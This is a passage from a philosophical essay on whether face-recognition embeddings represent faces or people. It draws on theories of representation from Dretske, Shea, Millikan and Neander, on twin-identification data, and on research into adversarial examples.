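d₁ and d₂ are the two networks' distances for the same pair of items, after rescaling, and t sets how strict the comparison is. If one distance is 1.5 times the other, the link counts as 0.67 when t is 1, but only as 0.02 when t is 0.1. With t at 0.1, average agreement fell to 39 percent of its original value for neighbours and 35 percent for links. Some fall was inevitable, since the formula can only lower the scores. More tellingly, the tendency of larger networks to agree more also weakened as the comparison became stricter.

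So networks seem to be converging more on which things belong together than on how far apart they are. It is less clear whether this convergence extends beyond local neighbourhoods. The shortest set of links always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these nearest-neighbour links make up at least half of the set. You and colleagues found that the results for links and for neighbours were almost perfectly correlated across the 204 pairs, but some of that correlation comes from this overlap.

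These comparisons included no face networks. The difference between neighbours and distances matters in practice for facial recognition, because two face networks could place the same people closest to Anna and still need different distance thresholds for declaring a match.

### Does agreement show what networks represent?

In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) accept that engineers can call activations representations without any theory of what the activations are about. They object when researchers infer from similar activations that networks represent the structure of reality. A similarity measure can show that two networks organise pictures in the same way, but it doesn't determine what any of their inner states represent.

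In the example with Anna and Maria, suppose that Anna wears a red coat in both of her pictures and Maria wears a blue one. Network A gives 3, 3 and 0 because it separates the two women. Another network might give the same numbers because it responds to red coats. The CKA of the two networks would then be 1, even though they respond to different things.

A fourth picture, of Anna in a blue coat, would lower the CKA to 0.33. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) argues more generally that alignment depends on the data used for the comparison as well as on the networks. A larger and more varied collection of pictures can rule out many explanations like the coat, but not all, because a state that responds to Anna will also respond to anything that looks exactly like her to the camera. Philosophers call this the disjunction problem.

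*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) raises a different objection to the Platonic hypothesis. It argues that a statistical model of reality, as Huh and colleagues use the term, is not a representation, so representations can't converge on it. A more modest version of the hypothesis avoids some of these difficulties. Networks may simply pick up the same statistical patterns because the same world produced their training data. Landau and Keren allow for this version and mainly criticize the stronger one.

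They also suggest that the results of Gröger and colleagues show the disjunction problem in practice, but the connection is weak. Gröger and colleagues found that chance inflated similarity scores, which they could correct for. The disjunction problem would remain even if every similarity score were accurate.

According to Landau and Keren, a stronger case must identify the vehicles in a network, explain how they contribute to success and failure at a task, and trace their causal role. Interventions can help with all three. Changing one number in Anna's embedding showed that the system uses that number to tell her from Maria. But the result would be the same whether the number represented a woman, the shape of a face or a pattern of light on a camera. Choosing among these requires a theory of what gives an inner state its content.

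## What do theories of mind require of a representation?

When an operator types "Anna" next to a template, that record stands for Anna because people intend it to. Shea (2018), in *Representation in Cognitive Science*, sets such cases aside because the intentions they depend on are themselves about things. Words may get their meaning from their users' thoughts, but thoughts can't all get theirs from further thoughts. Some inner states must therefore be about things without anyone interpreting them, and theories of mental representation try to explain which states those are and why. For a face network, the question is whether an embedding would represent anything if nobody ever labelled it.

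A network could represent things in this sense without being conscious. Shea deals mainly with unconscious processing, such as the kind that keeps a pedestrian from bumping into someone looking at a phone. But some philosophers hold that only conscious experience can give an inner state its content, and the theories below would not settle the matter for them. Representing a woman also requires much less than understanding what a woman is or what it means to let her into a building.

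### Carrying information

Tracks in the snow carry information about the animals in the woods, whether or not anyone reads them. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, built a theory of knowledge and belief on this everyday idea. A signal r carries the information that s is F if:

P(s is F | r, k) = 1, while P(s is F | k) < 1

P is the probability of what comes before the bar, given what comes after it, and k is what the receiver already knows. A fuel gauge's reading, r, carries the information that there is fuel in the tank only if the tank can't be empty given that reading.

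Dretske had reasons for not settling for a probability of 0.9. Suppose a message passes through two links, each of which is right 91 percent of the time. After both links, the message may be right only about 83 percent of the time. With a threshold of 0.9, the chain would then fail to carry the information even though each link carried it.

A match in a facial-recognition system doesn't meet this standard. In a search of millions of templates, false matches can outnumber true ones, so any match may well be wrong. At an office door, a match makes it very likely, but not certain, that Anna is there. Dretske discusses someone who sees Jimmy come through the door when it could have been his twin, Johnny. Even if Johnny rarely comes home at that hour, the light reaching the eye doesn't carry the information that this is Jimmy.

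Dretske softens the requirement by treating some conditions as fixed. A voltmeter's spring could weaken, but anyone who uses the meter assumes it won't. Similarly, the operator of a facial-recognition system in an office of 30 people could ignore the possibility of a perfect lookalike, unless two of them were twins.

Shea sets a much weaker requirement for carrying information: a state carries information about a condition if it makes the condition more or less probable, for a reason that also holds in new cases. Face embeddings easily carry information about identity in this sense, but they also carry it about head angle and lighting, and green leaves carry it about past sunlight. Representing must therefore require more than carrying information in this sense.

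For Dretske, recognising something also requires discarding information. A photograph of an apple records its colour, its size and the orange next to it, while the statement "that is an apple" leaves all this out. He argued that a computer that only passed on what it received wouldn't recognise anything, because it wouldn't respond to what its different inputs have in common. A face embedding is between the photograph and the statement. Very different pictures of Anna give similar embeddings, but a probe can still read the angle of her head from them. Only the system's final yes-or-no answer discards everything except whether the faces match.

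Dretske also gave learning a central role. A child who sees birds and other animals, and is corrected when she misnames them, develops an internal state that responds to birds. If she later calls an aeroplane a bird, that state has occurred without the information it developed to carry, and she has a false belief. FaceNet was trained in a similar way, on triplets containing two photographs of one person and one of someone else.

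In a later version of the theory, as the philosopher Stephen Stich summarises it, conditioning can make an inner state cause a movement because the state indicates something. Indicating that thing then becomes the state's function, which makes the state a representation and at least a proto-belief. A trained face embedding seems to qualify as a representation on this account, since training made the network's output depend on the embedding because the embedding varies with who is in the picture. "Proto-belief" sounds much too grand for an embedding, which may be a problem with the theory or just a poor choice of word.

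### Is a face network just a detector?

William Ramsey argued in 2007 that anyone who calls a state a representation should be able to explain what it does in the system that makes it one. Responding reliably to something isn't enough, he held, even when that is the state's function. He thought many states that scientists call representations are merely detectors, which go off when something happens and trigger the next step. A rifle's firing pin does that too. Its function is to move when someone pulls the trigger, but nobody thinks it represents the trigger to the cartridge.

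Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, make a similar point with falling dominoes. The first tile knocks over the second, which knocks over the third. The second tile's fall is enough to explain why the third fell, and saying that the second tile represents the first adds nothing to the explanation.

A face-recognition network looks like a row of dominoes. The photograph determines the first layer's activations, each layer determines the next, and the embedding and the stored template determine the similarity score that opens the door. An engineer could explain why the door opened on any occasion from these numbers alone, without treating them as representations.

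Shea replies that the firing pin's movements match the trigger's exactly, so mentioning anything farther away explains nothing more. Other systems reach the same result from many different inputs. The office door opens for Anna in glasses, in dim light and with her head turned. These pictures share no simple pattern of pixels, but Anna was in front of the camera each time. An explanation that leaves her out has to account for each picture separately, and it doesn't help predict which new pictures will open the door.

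This is a good reason to mention Anna in the explanation, but Ramsey could accept it and still call the embedding a very good detector, since a smoke alarm also responds to many different fires. He was more favourable to maps and models, because a system can use them as stand-ins for the things they model. If a facial-recognition system uses its embeddings in a similar way, they are more likely to meet his demand.

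### Who uses the distances between faces?

The distances between dots on a road map mirror the distances between towns. Theories of structural representation hold that inner states can represent things in the same way, with relations among the states mirroring relations among things in the world. Gerard O'Brien and Jon Opie defended a theory of this kind. Robert Cummins argued that a representation's structure determines its content, regardless of how the system uses it.

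Structural likeness is easy to find, however. Shea notes that the scattered pebbles on Horse Guards Parade in London correspond to the towns and rivers of India if the pebbles are paired with places in the right way. Paweł Gładziejewski and Marcin Miłkowski therefore require that the likeness help to explain the system's success, so that a poorer likeness would lead to more failures. Shea requires that later processing be systematically sensitive to the relation among the inner states, and that the corresponding relation in the world matter to the system's task.

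Shea contrasts rats with bees. Rats have place cells, brain cells that each respond to a particular location. Through experience, cells for neighbouring places come to activate one another, and the rat's brain uses these links to work out short routes. The links therefore represent which places are close together. Honeybees dance to show other bees where to find nectar, and the dances vary systematically with its direction. But a bee that follows a dance uses only that dance. Researchers can see how the dances are related, but the bees' behaviour doesn't depend on these relations, so Shea concludes that the relations represent nothing.

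Face matching resembles the rat's case in one important respect, because it always takes two embeddings and depends only on the relation between them. In the earlier three-number example, reversing the sign of the second number in Anna's embedding made the system match her photograph with Maria's. Reversing it in every embedding and every template would leave all the cosine similarities, and therefore all the decisions, unchanged. The second number matters only because of how it compares with the second number in other embeddings. Damaging that relation causes wrong matches, as Gładziejewski and Miłkowski's condition requires.

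Much of the structure that researchers have found in embedding space is more like the relations among bee dances. Hill and colleagues' map had a region for men and a region for women, and Leroy and colleagues measured how 40 attributes affect the distances between faces. An office door system doesn't calculate these regions or effects. It compares each new embedding with the templates, but doesn't compare Anna's template with Maria's.

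The system uses fairly little structure. When someone taps a badge, it matters only whether the similarity reaches the threshold, and this corresponds to a single relation in the world, being the same person. It's like a map that reliably shows whether two pins are in the same town but not how far apart the towns are. A police search that ranks the most similar people does use finer differences. But the training formulas don't require lookalikes to be closer together than other strangers, so the ranking may not match how alike people look.

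A face-matching system therefore meets the structural condition for sameness of person. It remains doubtful that the system uses the richer similarities that make embedding space look like a map of faces.

### Can training give an embedding a function?

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, teleosemantic theories hold that what a representation represents depends on the functions of the systems that use it or, in some versions, produce it. A heart, for example, pumps blood and makes a thumping noise, but only pumping is its function, because pumping kept animals with hearts alive. Ruth Millikan emphasises use, while Karen Neander emphasises production and holds that a perceptual state must have the function of responding to some feature of the surroundings. Her best-known example is the state that small, dark, moving things produce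 in toads.

A face network has no evolutionary past, so its functions would have to come from somewhere else. Goldstein and Levinstein argue in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2026) that training can supply them. Training tends to keep weights that reduce error, much as natural selection keeps traits that help animals reproduce. Unlike mutations, changes to the weights are not random, but Goldstein and Levinstein think this makes no difference, because both processes create a goal and a distinction between normal and abnormal ways of pursuing it.

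This is plausible for the weights, but an embedding is a set of activations. The embedding a network computes for a new employee may be a list of numbers that no network has produced before, so no process can have selected it. Millikan answers this kind of objection with the example of a chameleon that sits on an unusual carpet and turns a colour no chameleon has had before. The colour still has the function of matching the carpet, because the mechanism that produced it has the function of matching the chameleon to whatever it sits on. By the same reasoning, a new embedding gets its function from the network that computed it.

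Theories that emphasise use face a further complication, because different parts of ArcFace use the embedding during training and afterwards. In training, a layer of reference directions used it, and Deng and colleagues later discarded that layer. In a system that controls an office door, a short calculation and a threshold use the embedding, and an engineer wrote these rather than training them. FaceNet's training is closer to its later use, since the triplet loss works directly on the distances that the finished system compares. On a theory like Millikan's, an embedding in a working ArcFace system seems to get its function partly from training and partly from design.

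Shea accepts that design can give a device a function. But a designer's purposes are mental states, so functions from design can't explain where aboutness ultimately comes from. People also shape training by labeling the photographs and choosing the error formula. Shea's example of a child who learns to clap suggests that training can still produce functions that don't depend on those people's purposes. The parents decide when to smile, but the clapping gets its function from their smiles reinforcing it, not from any purpose they had for it.

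### Swampman

In 1987, Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and accidentally producing an exact duplicate of a human being. This duplicate, Swampman, would walk and talk like anyone else, but no part of him would have a history of selection. Theories that make representation depend on evolutionary history therefore imply that his inner states represent nothing. Landau and Keren point out that these theories also have trouble with AI systems, which are highly organised but didn't evolve.

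Shea accepts this result only for Swampman's first moments. He imagines two swamp monkeys, one that reaches for grapes and one that reaches 15 degrees to the right of any grape. At first, he says, neither monkey gets anything right or wrong. Once eating grapes has kept the first monkey alive and reinforced its habit, its reaching has a function and its inner states can begin to have content.

A network counterpart to Swampman would be a file identical to ArcFace's weights that a random number generator happened to produce. It would match faces exactly as well as the trained network, but on Shea's account it would have fewer ways than Swampman to acquire a function. Its weights stay the same during use, so it can't learn from feedback, and matching faces doesn't keep it running in the way that eating keeps a monkey alive. It might run for years without acquiring a function of its own, unless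 people kept and copied it because it worked.

This result is awkward because no test of the two files could show which one represents faces. But it doesn't count against the copies of ArcFace that engineers move between computers. Those copies exist because training produced the original, so they share its history.

### Tasks, and the relations that help to perform them

Shea's own theory combines function with information and structure. A system's history explains why it produces a certain result, and relations between its inner states and the world explain how it manages to. He calls a result a task function of the system if it meets two conditions:

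- The system produces the result robustly, which means in response to a range of inputs and in a range of circumstances.
- Evolution or learning from feedback has stabilised the result, or the result has helped an organism to survive, or someone designed the system to produce it.

His simplest example is a machine that moves along a line to a charging point. It has an inner state, r, that registers its position, and another, t, that sets its destination. In one version, t changes at random until the machine finds the charger, and charging then fixes t at its current value. Suppose the charger is at position 10. From then on, the machine calculates t − r and moves until the difference is zero. It moves right from position 4, where the difference is 6, and left from position 13, where the difference is −3.

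If a fault makes r three units too high, the machine stops at position 7, where r is 10. It fails to reach the charger because r misrepresents its position. When r is accurate, its correlation with the machine's position helps to explain how the machine succeeds. For Shea, this explanatory role makes r a representation of position. In general, a state represents a condition if its correlation with that condition plays a direct part in explaining how the system performs its task functions. Relations that mirror the world, like the links among a rat's place cells, can play the same part.

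In Dretske's later account, an inner state already indicates something before learning puts it to use. Shea allows the state's correlation with what it indicates to develop together with the behaviour it guides, and he gives the training of an artificial neural network as an example.

A face network fits this account quite well. It gives photographs of the same person similar embeddings across a wide range of lighting, cameras and haircuts, and training stabilised this result. Its embeddings vary with the person in the picture, and this explains how later matching can succeed. Training adjusts the weights in response to errors instead of rewarding successes, but Shea's definition also covers learning from bad outcomes and near misses.

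Shea also proposes that a correlation matters if strengthening it should make the system succeed more often and weakening it should make the system fail more often. If an embedding depended more closely on who is in the picture, the system would make fewer wrong matches, whereas a closer dependence on head angle would not improve matching and might worsen it. The test therefore picks out identity rather than head angle, although probes can read both from the embedding.

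The fit is weaker for effects on the world. The monkey gets a grape, while a face network by itself only produces a list of numbers. The whole system affects the world when it lets the right person into the building, but it has this task because people designed it that way. A strict reader could object that training gave the network a function with no effect outside the computer, and that the door's function comes from its designers and so can't be a source of underived content.

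Shea's theory allows for such mixed cases. Robustness and stabilisation come in degrees, and he holds that less typical task functions can still produce genuine content, though calling the states representations then explains less. On this view, a face network probably does have representations, but it is a less typical case than a monkey.

### Recognising the same thing under different conditions

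Tyler Burge sets a stricter requirement in *Origins of Objectivity* (2010). He ties perceptual representation to perceptual constancy, the ability to pick out the same thing or property even when the signals reaching the senses change. A white page looks white at noon and at dusk, although much less light reaches the eye at dusk. A bacterium that swims towards food may only be registering the chemicals that touch it, and Burge sees no need to describe that as representation.

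Face networks do something very like perceptual constancy. Hill and colleagues' network told people apart despite changes in head angle and lighting, and its embeddings also kept information about the angle and lighting, much as a person can see both that a page is white and that it is in shadow.

Constancy requires more than being unaffected by changes. A program that answered "face" to every photograph of a face would be unaffected by lighting, but it couldn't tell one person from another. According to Burge, perception separates what is in the world from the conditions in which the perceiver encounters it. A face network learns this separation only as far as its training pictures require. If hair stays much the same across each person's pictures, as in the collection Dias and colleagues used, the network may treat a haircut as part of the person.

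Burge also regards perception as something that whole animals do, and he rejects attempts to reduce accurate representation to biological usefulness. Some face networks meet the part of his requirement that experiments can test, at least for lighting and head angle. It is disputed whether this ability counts as perception in a program that isn't part of an animal.

### Representing someone who isn't there

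People can think about a friend who is away. Many philosophers treat this ability as a mark of genuine representation, because a state that occurs only while its object acts on the senses may be only a response to it. Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya use the term causal decoupling for the requirement that a state representing a snake, for example, be able to occur when no snake is present. This happens when someone remembers a snake, plans a walk that avoids snakes or mistakes a rope for one.

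Face networks are normally feed-forward: signals run in one direction, from the picture to the embedding. Such a network can mistake a lookalike for Anna, so its embedding for Anna can occur without her. But it produces an embedding only when a picture goes in, so it can't recall Anna's face between photographs.

A template, however, stays in the database while Anna is on holiday. If a stranger taps her badge, the system compares the stranger's embedding with the template, which stands in for Anna in her absence. This looks more like the kind of work Ramsey requires of a representation.

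But a lock does something similar. Its pins fit one key and keep their shape while the key is in someone's pocket, and few people would say that the lock represents the key. A lock responds only to the shape that touches it, while a template can match very different pictures of the same person. Yet both are used only when something arrives to be compared with them. A rat can use its place cells to work out a route to food somewhere else, whereas an ordinary facial-recognition system doesn't use Anna's template to work out anything about her while she is away. So the template does stand in for an absent person, but only for comparison.

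### Language models, and the demand for expectations

Goldstein and Levinstein concluded that language models meet five conditions drawn from theories of representation. Their main example is Othello-GPT, a language model trained only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. Probes on its activations classified each of the 64 squares as black, white or empty, with an error rate of 1.7 percent. When researchers changed the activations that stood for a square, the model's predicted moves changed accordingly.

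The same conditions give a more mixed result for a face network:

| Condition | Language models, according to Goldstein and Levinstein | Face network |
|---|---|---|
| Inner states carry information about the world | Probes can read the Othello board | Met in Shea's weak sense |
| Inner states affect what the system does | Changing the activations changes the moves | Met for identity |
| Inner states take part in something like ordinary reasoning | Some models handle new cases sensibly, but others fail simple puzzles | Not met |
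| Relations among inner states mirror relations in the world | Colour words are arranged somewhat like the colours people see | Met for sameness of person, doubtful for finer similarities |
| A process of selection produced them | Training | Training, if it counts as selection |

The third condition comes from Fodor, who held that mental representations must interact in the ways that thoughts do. A person who knows that Anna is abroad and sees someone who looks like her at the door can conclude that it must be her sister. A face network has no mechanism for drawing such a conclusion.

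Goldstein and Levinstein acknowledge that some of these conditions come in degrees, and that even a robot vacuum cleaner may partly meet some of them. They also distinguish representing from having a mind with beliefs and desires, which would require stable dispositions to act. They consider the evidence about such dispositions inconclusive. So even a face network that met all five conditions wouldn't necessarily believe anything.

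Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya reach the opposite conclusion about feed-forward networks, using a face as their example. Suppose a network has learned to judge age from wrinkles and long earlobes, and it classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old. The network responded to wrinkles that were there, and nothing inside it could ever show that anything had gone wrong, although people would call the classification a mistake. By contrast, someone who takes a rope for a snake assumes that it could move and bite, and she can discover her mistake when it turns out to be a rope.

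They propose that a representation is a guess about something partly hidden, with expectations that can turn out to be false. They simulated a small circuit that works this way, with a unit that stands for salt. The expectations are that salt will look white and taste salty. Seeing something white activates the unit. If the system then tastes the substance and it isn't salty, an error unit becomes active and inhibits the salt unit.

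Critics of teleosemantics object that a system's history lies outside the system and so can't affect what happens inside it. The flies that a frog's ancestors caught, for example, have no effect on what its brain does now. Shea could agree that history is not a present cause. He thinks history explains why the frog has a fly detector, while the detector's present relation to flies explains how the frog gets fed.

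The requirement that a system be able to detect its own errors is also very strong. It could rule out representation in simple animals that fall for the same trick every time, and perhaps even in parts of human vision. In a well-known illusion, one of two equal lines still looks longer than the other after the viewer has measured both.

A feed-forward face network fails this test, but a complete facial-recognition system comes closer to passing it. When someone taps Anna's badge, the system in effect predicts that the camera's picture will give an embedding close to Anna's template. If the prediction fails, the door stays shut. The system is like the salt circuit but with only one pattern, that the badge and the face belong together. It has no other way to detect an error, so if Anna's twin borrows the badge and her face matches, the system will never discover the mistake. A colleague who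 greets the twin as Anna may soon notice that she knows nothing about yesterday's meeting.

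## What is a face embedding about, and can it be wrong?

We can't tell whether a face embedding is wrong until we know what it is about. If Anna's twin borrows her badge and the office door opens, most people would say that the facial-recognition system made a mistake. But if the embedding is only about what a face looks like, it may have been accurate, because the twin does look like Anna.

### Four things an embedding could be about

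Suppose Anna stands in front of the camera and the network computes an embedding. If the embedding represents anything, it could represent:

- the pattern of pixels in the photograph
- the visible surface of a face, with its shape and colouring
- a person, in this case Anna
- a position among the people in the training set, such as "close to person 12 and far from person 40,000"

The activations fit all four. The same pixels always produce the same embedding, the pixels came from light that bounced off a face, and the face is Anna's. The position among the training identities fits because ArcFace's training gave each of 85,000 people a reference direction, and anyone with these directions can calculate the embedding's cosine similarity to each. They can also recover the embedding from its similarities to 512 of the directions, provided none of the 512 is a weighted sum of the others. The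 embedding and the list of similarities therefore carry the same information.

The embedding represents all four things on the list if carrying information about something is enough to represent it, as it is on the loosest of the three levels that Baker and colleagues distinguish.

A face embedding cannot be wrong about the pixels or about its own position among the reference directions. The network calculates the embedding from the pixels, so it always fits them, and its actual angles to the reference directions determine its position. An embedding can be wrong only if it is about something beyond the calculation, such as a face or a person.

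### Why a false match doesn't mean "either of the two"

Suppose Maria, who isn't related to Anna, arrives in poor light, and the system matches her photograph with Anna's template. An engineer would call this a false match. Fodor's disjunction problem is that it isn't obvious what justifies calling it false. Landau and Keren illustrate the problem with a brain state that dogs normally cause, but that a horse can also cause in poor light. If a state represents whatever causes it, this one represents "dog, or horse in poor light", so it isn't in error when a horse causes it. By the same reasoning, an embedding close to Anna's template would mean "Anna, or Maria in poor light", and the match would be correct.

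A state need not represent its usual cause. In a search of millions of templates, false matches can outnumber true ones, but that would not make a match with Anna's template about strangers.

Fodor's own answer was that mistakes depend on correct cases, but not the other way round. Horses cause the dog state only because dogs do, whereas dogs would still cause it if horses didn't. This account fits Maria's case quite well. A better network might stop matching her with Anna and still match Anna's photographs. But a change that stopped Anna's photographs from matching her template would probably stop Maria's too, because Maria matches it only by resembling Anna.

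Fodor's account works less well for twins. If the camera can't distinguish Anna from her twin, no change to the network could stop one of them from matching without stopping the other. The account then seems to imply that the state means "Anna or her twin".

### What produces the state and what uses it

On teleosemantic theories, Maria's match is an error because a state with a function can fail to perform it. The theories differ on which function determines what the state is about. Suppose a toad snaps at a small, dark strip of cardboard moving past it. Neander looks at what produces the toad's inner state and concludes that it represents a small, dark, moving thing, so the toad has seen correctly. Millikan looks at what uses the state and concludes that it represents food, because snapping helps the toad only if it catches food. On her view, the toad has mistaken the cardboard for food.

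A face network can respond only to what affects the light that reaches the camera, such as the shape and colouring of a face. Anna and her twin affect that light differently only if they look different. A theory like Neander's therefore suggests that the embedding is about the look of a face. But the door does its job only if the person it lets in is the one who enrolled, so a theory like Millikan's suggests that the embedding is about a person. Maria's match is an error on both theories, because she is not Anna and doesn't really look like her, while the twin's match is an error only on Millikan's, because the twin does look like Anna.

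The pixels also help to produce the embedding, so anyone who holds that an embedding is about what produces it must explain why it isn't about the pixels. Neander answers that a system responds to nearby causes, such as light, as a means of responding to things farther away. Face networks are trained to give similar embeddings to very different pixel patterns that show the same person, which supports her answer. But the training labels are identities, not descriptions of looks, so the training could equally support the view that the embedding is about the person rather than the face. A defender of Neander could reply that a person's identity can affect a camera only through her looks.

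Millikan's approach implies that nobody can work out what an embedding is about by studying only the network. Suppose a developer puts the same network in a game that finds each player's celebrity double. Matching Anna with a singer is now a success, so the embedding that was about a person at the office door would be about a look in the game, even though all 512 numbers are the same. This is surprising but not absurd, since the same blue line can be a river on one map and a railway on another.

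### How facts outside the system can matter

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) also argue that what an AI system's output is about depends partly on facts outside the system. They start from Saul Kripke's theory of names. Parents name their son, other people pick up the name from them, and eventually someone who has never met him uses it. She still refers to him, even if most of her beliefs about him are false, because her use of the name goes back to him.

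Cappelen and Dever apply this idea to an imaginary program that rates loan applicants. They suggest its outputs are about being a high risk because its programmers labelled past applicants as high or low risk, and training rewarded it for matching those labels. By the same reasoning, a face network's matches would be about being the same person, because the training labels sort photographs by person.

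Mistakes in the labels bring back the disjunction problem. Suppose a programmer wrongly labels three reliable borrowers, A, B and C, as high risk. The program represents "high risk, or one of A, B and C" if it represents whatever all the applicants with that label have in common, but "high risk" if it represents what the programmer meant to mark. The same question would arise for a face network if a few of Maria's photographs were filed under Anna's name in its training set.

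If a program represents the simplest property that gives it a low error, which property it represents might depend even on the formula that measures errors in training. Suppose a program lowers the probability it gives the right answer from 0.01 to 0.001. The Brier score, a common formula, raises the penalty by less than 2 percent, from 1.960 to 1.996. Log-loss, the type of formula that ArcFace uses, raises it by 50 percent, from 2 to 3, so it pushes a program harder to avoid confident mistakes.

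Cappelen and Dever recommend choosing whichever of these interpretations gives a system's users the most knowledge. At an office door, this favours "same person", since learning that Anna has arrived is more useful than learning that someone with a face like hers has. The rule also makes an embedding's content depend on people's interests. That may be fine for explaining a decision to a bank's customer, but it leaves open what an embedding would be about if nobody interpreted it.

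Their account of names is more helpful for templates. Following the philosopher Gareth Evans, they suggest that a file of information is about its main source, even if the information fits someone else better. On this account, Anna's template is about Anna because it came from her photograph, even if her twin's next photograph is closer to it than Anna's next one.

Evans also thought the main source could change. In his example, a young man nicknamed Turnip leaves his village, and many years later the villagers mistake a newcomer for him. As they learn more about the newcomer, "Turnip" gradually comes to refer to him instead. The same could happen in a facial-recognition system that averages every accepted photograph into the template. If Anna moved abroad and her twin used the badge every day, the template would eventually be about the twin.

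### Is a match between twins a mistake?

Parde, Strehle and colleagues (2023), in *Twin Identification over Viewpoint Change*, tested how well people and a face network can tell identical twins apart. They used 40 pairs of photographs showing the same person, 40 showing identical twins, and 40 showing unrelated people of the same gender and race and of similar age. They cropped out most of the hair so that people and the network had the same information. One photograph in each pair showed a face from the front, and the other showed a face from the front, turned by 45 degrees, or in full profile.

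The researchers split 87 students into three groups of 29, one for each viewpoint, and warned them that some pairs might be twins. The students rated each pair on a five-point scale from "sure they are different" to "sure they are the same". Their average AUCs, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, were:

| Second photograph | Same person or unrelated people? | Same person or twins? |
|---|---|---|
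| From the front | 0.969 | 0.874 |
| Turned 45° | 0.933 | 0.691 |
| Full profile | 0.869 | 0.652 |

Parde and colleagues report that the network's AUC was 1.0 for unrelated people and 0.96 for twins. Both the network and the students did worse as the viewpoints diverged, but the network matched or beat every student in all but one condition.

This is compatible with a NIST test that the twin study describes. NIST set each algorithm's threshold so that one in 10,000 pairs of different people would match, and no algorithm could then detect a twin posing as the other. AUC measures only whether same-person pairs score higher than twin pairs, not whether a given threshold separates them. Suppose same-person pairs score 0.8, twins 0.7 and strangers 0.1. The AUC for twins is then a perfect 1, but at a threshold of 0.5 every twin pair would match, even though strangers would not.

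So embeddings can contain the information needed to distinguish twins even when the system matches them. In the example, 0.7 may accurately measure how alike the twins look. The system's mistake is to treat any score above 0.5 as showing the same person. An embedding is more like the description "a face like this", while a match is more like the sentence "this is the same person", which is false of twins.

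The students' ratings give some evidence that the similarity score measures likeness. In six of the nine combinations of pair type and viewpoint, the network gave higher scores to pairs that the students were more inclined to call the same person, with correlations from 0.38 to 0.63. There was no significant correlation in the other three.

A follower of Millikan could still argue that the embedding itself is about a person, because the door uses it only to check identity. But everyone can agree that the twins look alike and that the door shouldn't have opened.

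### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to make a network give a wrong output. The change to a picture is often too small for people to notice, but many tiny changes can add up. Suppose a unit has a weight of 0.01 or −0.01 for each of the 37,632 numbers in a face crop. An attacker changes every number by 1 on the 0-to-255 scale, raising it where the weight is positive and lowering it where the weight is negative. After the usual scaling, this raises the unit's sum by about 2.9. Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically change the sum by only about 0.015.

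It's natural to see this as a plain malfunction. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that the altered pictures often contain patterns that really do help to classify pictures. They define a feature as any function f that turns a picture x into a number. If the label y is either 1 or −1, a feature is useful when:

average of y · f(x) > 0

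This means that the feature tends to have the same sign as the label. A feature is robust if it stays useful even when an attacker makes the most harmful change δ that the rules allow:

average of the lowest value of y · f(x + δ) > 0

Ordinary training rewards a network for using any feature that predicts the label, whether or not it is robust or visible to people.

To test this, Ilyas and colleagues took pictures from CIFAR-10, which has ten categories, and altered each one slightly so that an ordinary network put it in a randomly chosen category. They then labelled the picture with that category. To a person, the pictures look mislabelled, with dogs called cats, for example. But a new network trained on them classified 63.3 percent of unaltered test pictures correctly, compared with 95.3 percent after ordinary training and 10 percent for guessing.

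A little of this success may have come from visible features that leaked into the alterations, so the researchers also ran a harder version, in which they gave all the pictures from any one category the same wrong label. The visible features now consistently pointed to the wrong answer, but the new network still got 43.7 percent right. The alterations must have contained patterns that also occur in normal pictures of the categories. On this view, an altered dog that a network classifies as a cat has something in common with cats, and the classification looks like a mistake to us only because we can't see what they share.

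*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2023) questions how much these patterns have to do with cats. Li and colleagues trained networks on pictures containing only non-robust features, using ordinary training with labels and three methods that don't need labels. They measured how well a simple classifier could use what each network had learned. On CIFAR-10, the worst of the four methods reached only 31 percent of the accuracy it reached with normal pictures. With only robust features, the worst result was 79 percent. Li and colleagues conclude that non-robust features are more like shortcuts for one kind of training. But they extracted these features from networks trained with labels, so other methods may rely on different non-robust features. A shortcut can also be a real pattern in the world, even if only some networks learn to use it.

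*Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) suggests that many non-robust features may be small details that people also see, such as a dog's nose or a cat's whiskers. An attacker can change these details without changing the rest of the animal.

Crawford, Khanna and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal*, argue that some adversarial examples exploit real patterns, while others exploit a blind spot in one particular set of weights. They call the latter adversarial bugs. To tell them apart, they train four more networks in the same way from different random starting weights, and calculate:

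score = D(original, altered) / typical D for normal pictures from the two categories

D measures how much the four networks' average predictions differ between two pictures. A score of 1 means the alteration changes their predictions as much as a real change of category would. A score near 0 means their predictions hardly change, so the alteration probably exploits a bug in the network under attack.

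When the attacker could make only very small changes, a sizeable share of the successful examples were bugs. With larger changes, most of the successful examples used patterns that the other networks had also learned. Crawford and colleagues also randomly flipped, cropped, rotated and recoloured the altered pictures. Ordinary adversarial examples kept their wrong label 95.1 percent of the time, while examples designed not to affect the other networks went back to the right label 85.7 percent of the time. The researchers think there is probably a continuum between the two kinds.

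These three experiments didn't use face networks, but they suggest how to think about a photograph of Maria that someone has altered to match Anna's template. If the alteration copies a pattern that helps to identify Anna in normal photographs, a theory like Neander's might count the embedding as accurate about that pattern. The match would still be false, because the photograph shows Maria. If the alteration exploits a bug, the embedding has no such pattern to be accurate about, and the error is a malfunction.

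The embedding would be accurate in both cases if it were about the pixels. Cappelen and Dever discuss a similar possibility for a stop-sign detector, which may really detect a complicated property of photographs, which they call S, that usually goes with stop signs. An altered picture that fools the detector would then have S, and the detector would be right. Calling this a misclassification assumes that the detector is about stop signs.

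But avoiding errors this way has a serious drawback, because networks that detect different properties could never disagree about a photograph. Each would be about only the property it detects. Cappelen and Dever note that two networks trained on the same pictures can end up detecting different properties. So when one network matches the altered photograph of Maria with Anna and four others don't, we would have to say that all five were right about different things.

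### The image or what it shows

If a face embedding represents anything, it more plausibly represents what the image shows than the image itself. Turning down the lights changes almost every pixel in Anna's photograph, but the network still places it close to her other photographs. Probes can also recover head angle and lighting from the embedding, and these are facts about the scene in front of the camera.

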